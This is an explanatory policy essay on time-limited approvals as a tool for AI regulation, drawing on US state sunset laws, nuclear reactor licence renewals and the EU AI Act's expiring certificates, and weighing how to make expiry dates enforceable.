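American states have tried expiring approvals on their own agencies. Under a sunset law, an agency closes on a fixed date unless the legislature votes to continue it. According to the Congressional Research Service (2011), the Colorado chapter of Common Cause, a public interest group, popularised these laws after struggling to reform the state's regulators. Colorado passed the first one in 1976.

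*The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982) surveyed all 35 states that then had sunset laws. Those states had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies. The table covers the roughly 1,130 for which the states reported an outcome.

| Year | Agencies with a known outcome | Ended | Changed | Kept much as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 44 | 25% | 43% | 32% |
| 1978 | 162 | 23% | 44% | 33% |
| 1979 | 323 | 16% | 30% | 54% |
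| 1980 | 217 | 18% | 39% | 43% |
| 1981 | 383 | 17% | 40% | 43% |

Ending almost one agency in five is less strict than it looks, because some of those agencies had already stopped working. Mississippi scheduled 16 for review in 1980 and found only one still functioning. Most states also began with small regulatory bodies, such as the one for horseshoers in Illinois, and closing these would rarely put anyone in danger. The changes to agencies may matter more than the closures. They included adding members of the public to boards and tightening disciplinary procedures, and a third of the states saw agencies "cleaning shop" before their reviews. However, these are the impressions of the officials who ran the reviews, and Common Cause, which published the survey, had campaigned for sunset laws since 1976.

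Many legislatures couldn't keep up, and half the states complained that reviews took too long. In 1977 the Alabama House voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours, and it did much the same the next year, so the agencies that survived were renewed without a serious review.

Lobbying was the other main problem. Legislatures accepted an average of 69 percent of the evaluators' recommendations, and officials said they rejected the others mainly because of pressure from professional associations. In North Carolina, lawyers and doctors objected to proposals about their oversight boards, and legislators complained that the sunset commission cost too much and took too long. In 1981 the legislature took away the commission's staff and repealed automatic termination. Colorado and Maryland faced similar complaints but kept their laws, though Colorado lengthened its review cycle from six years to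 ten.

Other states also gave up on sunset laws. South Dakota suspended its law in 1979, according to The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*. The Mercatus Center counted five states that had repealed their laws by 2014 and only three that had never had one. In Texas, which still has its law, each agency first evaluates itself and a commission's staff then do their own analysis, according to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026). After public hearings, the commission advises the legislature, and the agency ends automatically if lawmakers do not act. Stephens attributed Texas's success partly to a well-financed, professional staff.

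### Nuclear licences

Expiring licences for nuclear reactors are closer to AI reviews, because they concern the safety of a working system that many people depend on. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a reactor for 40 years and can then extend the licence by 20 years at a time. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's License Renewal Program* (2007) explains that the 40-year limit was based on economic and antitrust considerations, not on an estimate of how long a reactor stays safe.

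By April 2007 the NRC had renewed the licences of 48 reactors, and the audit mentions no refusals. The NRC's *Reactor License Renewal* puts the total at 94 by January 2022. The Department of Energy lists 25 reactors that had received a second renewal by June 2026, which lets them run for up to 80 years.

The 2007 auditors examined 458 passages from NRC staff reports to see how staff had assessed plants' operating experience, meaning the plants' record of past problems and repairs. In about 76 percent, staff either described no method and gave no specific support for their conclusion, or nearly repeated the applicant's text. For example, the owner of the Millstone plant in Connecticut wrote that replacements had "generally trended downward" under its corrosion programme, and the NRC's report contained almost the same sentence. Staff also said they did not generally search plants' databases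 of faults and repairs.

This record is consistent with lenient reviewing but doesn't prove it. The auditors accepted that staff might have made checks without describing them, and NRC staff said that applicants might have copied some of the shared wording from the agency's own guidance. The auditors had also chosen the applications by judgement, not at random. The NRC agreed to seven of their eight recommendations, and by 2010 the inspector general was satisfied with the changes. GAO's *Nuclear Reactor License Renewal* (2013) found that staff had generally followed the revised guidance, but it did not assess the quality of their reviews. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC FY 2026 Annual Plan* (2026) schedules another audit of the programme.

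A count of refusals also leaves out owners who never apply or who withdraw. Preparing an application took about two years and $20 million, so the owner of a plant in poor condition might not submit one. The NRC's *Status of Initial License Renewal Applications and Industry Initiatives* records that the owner of Crystal River 3 in Florida withdrew its application on 6 February 2013 and the plant shut permanently two weeks later.

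A renewal is not always final. Beyond Nuclear's *Relicensing U.S. commercial nuclear power stations* reports that in February 2022, after appeals by the campaign group and others, the NRC rescinded second renewals it had already approved and ordered a new review. Judging by the number of second renewals since then, the reversal seems to have delayed the programme more than it changed the outcome.

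An expired licence does not necessarily stop a reactor either. If the owner files an adequate renewal application at least five years before the licence ends, the plant can keep running until the NRC decides. Owners therefore have a reason to apply early, but if the regulator is slow, the plant keeps running by default. The NRC can also waive the five-year rule, as it did in March 2023 for Diablo Canyon in California, whose owner had withdrawn a renewal application in 2018 but later wanted to keep the plant open.

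### When routine renewal is a bad sign

A regulator that renews every licence may be biased, or holders may have fixed their problems before applying. Suppose 15 of 100 plants are unsafe ten years before their licences end. Because of the deadline, owners repair 8 of the unsafe plants and close 5. The other 95 plants apply for renewal, and the regulator approves them all, including 2 that are still unsafe. Without the deadline, all 15 unsafe plants would have kept running. If no owner had repaired or closed a plant, the same regulator would also have approved every application, leaving 15 unsafe plants in operation.

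To tell these cases apart, researchers could check whether plants close to their deadlines fix faults faster than similar plants with many years left. They could also ask a second team to judge some of the applications without knowing the first team's verdicts. Routine renewal is reassuring if plants improve before the deadline and the second team agrees with the approvals, but it suggests bias if plants don't improve and the second team would have refused some applications.

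Neither result seems to exist for reactors. Owners must set up programmes to manage ageing parts, and NRC inspectors check those programmes after renewal, usually before the plant passes 40 years. This should produce improvements, though the 2007 audit found that the agency had planned the inspections poorly. A regulator's threat to refuse renewal can work for a while without being carried out, but probably not for decades, because owners may try less hard if they come to believe that the NRC will never refuse a renewal.

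### The EU's expiring certificates

Under the EU's AI Act, approvals expire for some of the systems it classes as high-risk. If the Act requires an outside assessment, a notified body (an independent organisation authorised to assess such systems) issues a certificate. According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, a certificate lasts up to five years for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, and up to four years for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The notified body can extend a certificate at the provider's request after reassessing the system, and can suspend or withdraw it early. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that amendments made in July 2026 did not change these terms.

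Few of the uses in Annex III will need such a certificate. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the amendments, notified bodies are currently involved there only for biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces. A high-risk system used to handle asylum cases, for example, would normally have no certificate to expire. Article 44 also does not require customers to switch off a system they bought while its certificate was valid.

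Four years is a long time for some kinds of AI. GPT-4o, for example, was ChatGPT's default model for less than a third of that time. An expiry date works better for a system that changes slowly, such as a face-recognition gate at an airport, than for a model its developer replaces every year.

The Act treats systems already on the market differently. The amendments postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Whether and when these rules apply to a system introduced before the relevant date depends mostly on who uses it and whether its design changes.

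| System | When it must comply |
|---|---|
| High-risk system introduced after the relevant date | From the start |
| High-risk system introduced earlier | Only if its design changes significantly after that date |
| High-risk system introduced earlier and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| AI that generates text, images, audio or video, introduced before 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026, for the duty to mark its output as AI-generated |

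Under the exemption, a company that lawfully sells one unit of an Annex III system on 1 December 2027 can keep selling identical units to private customers afterwards without meeting the new requirements. The Act's bans still apply.

The exemption for systems that were lawful when people bought them has no end date for private users, and nobody has to show that replacing a particular system would cost too much. It also gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline, much as India's late-clearance schemes gave developers a reason to build early. A company keeps the exemption if it leaves an old system alone but may lose it by redesigning the system to make it safer. Replacing all these systems at once would be expensive, which is a fair argument for sparing them, but the EU could have given private users a later deadline, as it did for public authorities.

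### A permission that lapses by itself

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a stricter arrangement, in which every high-risk system would need a digital certificate for a particular use in a particular place. Assessors would score the system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. It would have to pass on all five, so good accuracy could not make up for a missing off switch. A system missing required evidence would at least need human review before it could get a certificate.

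Certificates would expire, and regulators could revoke them after a serious incident. A system would also lose its permission automatically if its scores fell below the thresholds. Saparning predicts that insurers would enforce this by refusing to cover uncertified systems, so a hospital that kept using one would have to pay for any harm itself.

No one has tried the proposal, and its details need work. It defines the risk score as the likelihood and severity of harm but approves systems that score above a minimum, so presumably safer systems are meant to score higher. Automatic lapse would also need a correction for repeated checks, like the one in clinical trials, or a safe system would eventually fail a check by chance and lose its approval. The proposal also has no plan for a hospital whose triage tool loses its certificate during a night shift.

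### What gives an expiry date force

A regulator will hesitate to let a permission lapse if nothing can take the system's place. A hospital could prepare by having nurses do triage without the AI tool for one shift a week, which would keep up their skills and show how many staff a shutdown would need. In the earlier worked example, a tested replacement that cut the reversal cost from 10 units to 3 would change the right decision from keeping the system that did 1 unit of harm per period to withdrawing it.

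A staged shutdown reduces the disruption further. The developer could stop taking new customers three months before the permission ends, then move routine work to the replacement, and move emergency departments last. If the replacement failed on routine work, the hospital would find out before its emergency department relied on it. Reviewers would still need the power to stop a plainly dangerous system at once.

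Reviews also need enough staff. The median state sunset review took about 500 hours. At that rate, reviewing 100 AI systems in one year would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 people working 1,800 hours each. Spreading the expiry dates evenly over four years would cut this to seven people. Complex systems would need far more time than simple ones. Tennessee allowed 6,000 hours to review its mental health department and fewer than 50 for four agricultural boards.

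Approvals that expire need a limit on extensions, or they can again continue by default. The EU's AI Act has both strong and weak limits. A company testing a high-risk system in real conditions gets six months and may extend the test once, by up to another six, although it only has to notify the authority and explain why. Emergency permission to use a system before its assessment is finished lasts for "a limited period", with no maximum. The weakest limit is on some of the European Commission's powers to add to the Act's rules, which last five years but renew automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

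A sensible limit would also depend on who caused the delay. One short extension would protect a system that might be safe if the holder applied on time and the reviewer was late, but the permission should lapse if the holder sent its evidence late. A government can still rewrite such a rule, as the Trump administration did when it gave US agencies until April 2026 to make their riskiest AI comply.

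### Disruption and lobbying

Even a well-run sunset clause will sometimes stop useful systems, and the prospect of expiry can do harm earlier. A hospital may not retrain its staff around a tool that could lose its permission in two years, and a developer may not build the tool at all. Early decisions on renewal would reduce this uncertainty. The NRC usually takes 22 months to decide a renewal without a hearing, so an owner who applies five years ahead should have an answer about three years before the old licence ends. An AI developer with a four-year certificate could apply a year ahead, which would give its customers several months to prepare if the renewal were refused.

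Expiring approvals still work poorly when an AI system has no replacement and a brief interruption could kill people. In those cases, a regulator could let the permission to sell new copies expire but allow existing users to continue under closer monitoring. This would at least keep new users from becoming dependent on the system while reviewers finished the overdue review.

Deadlines attract lobbyists, who know when the decision will come and what they stand to lose. The public has less reason to attend hearings. In 70 percent of the states that Stephens surveyed, the average hearing drew 25 people or fewer, and a third of respondents heard only from the licensed professions. In Texas, the two professions whose boards avoided the largest number of recommended reforms in 1979 were also the largest campaign donors among those under review, though the donations may not have been the cause.

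This influence is still present under open-ended permissions, but it is less visible because a company that benefits from inaction may not need to lobby anyone. A sunset clause forces the company to argue for renewal, and a legislature or regulator that gives in has to do so in a recorded decision. In North Carolina, legislators gave doctors and lawyers what they wanted, but had to repeal part of the law in public to do it.

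Expiry dates affect how much pressure approval holders can apply together. Common Cause advised states to review related agencies at the same time, which makes it easier to compare them and spot duplication. For AI, reviewing every hospital triage tool in the same month would show which performed best. But it would also give all their developers a reason to campaign together, and hospitals would have no approved rival to switch to if several failed. Staggered dates would avoid both problems, and reviewers could still compare the tools if every developer had to report the same measurements each year.
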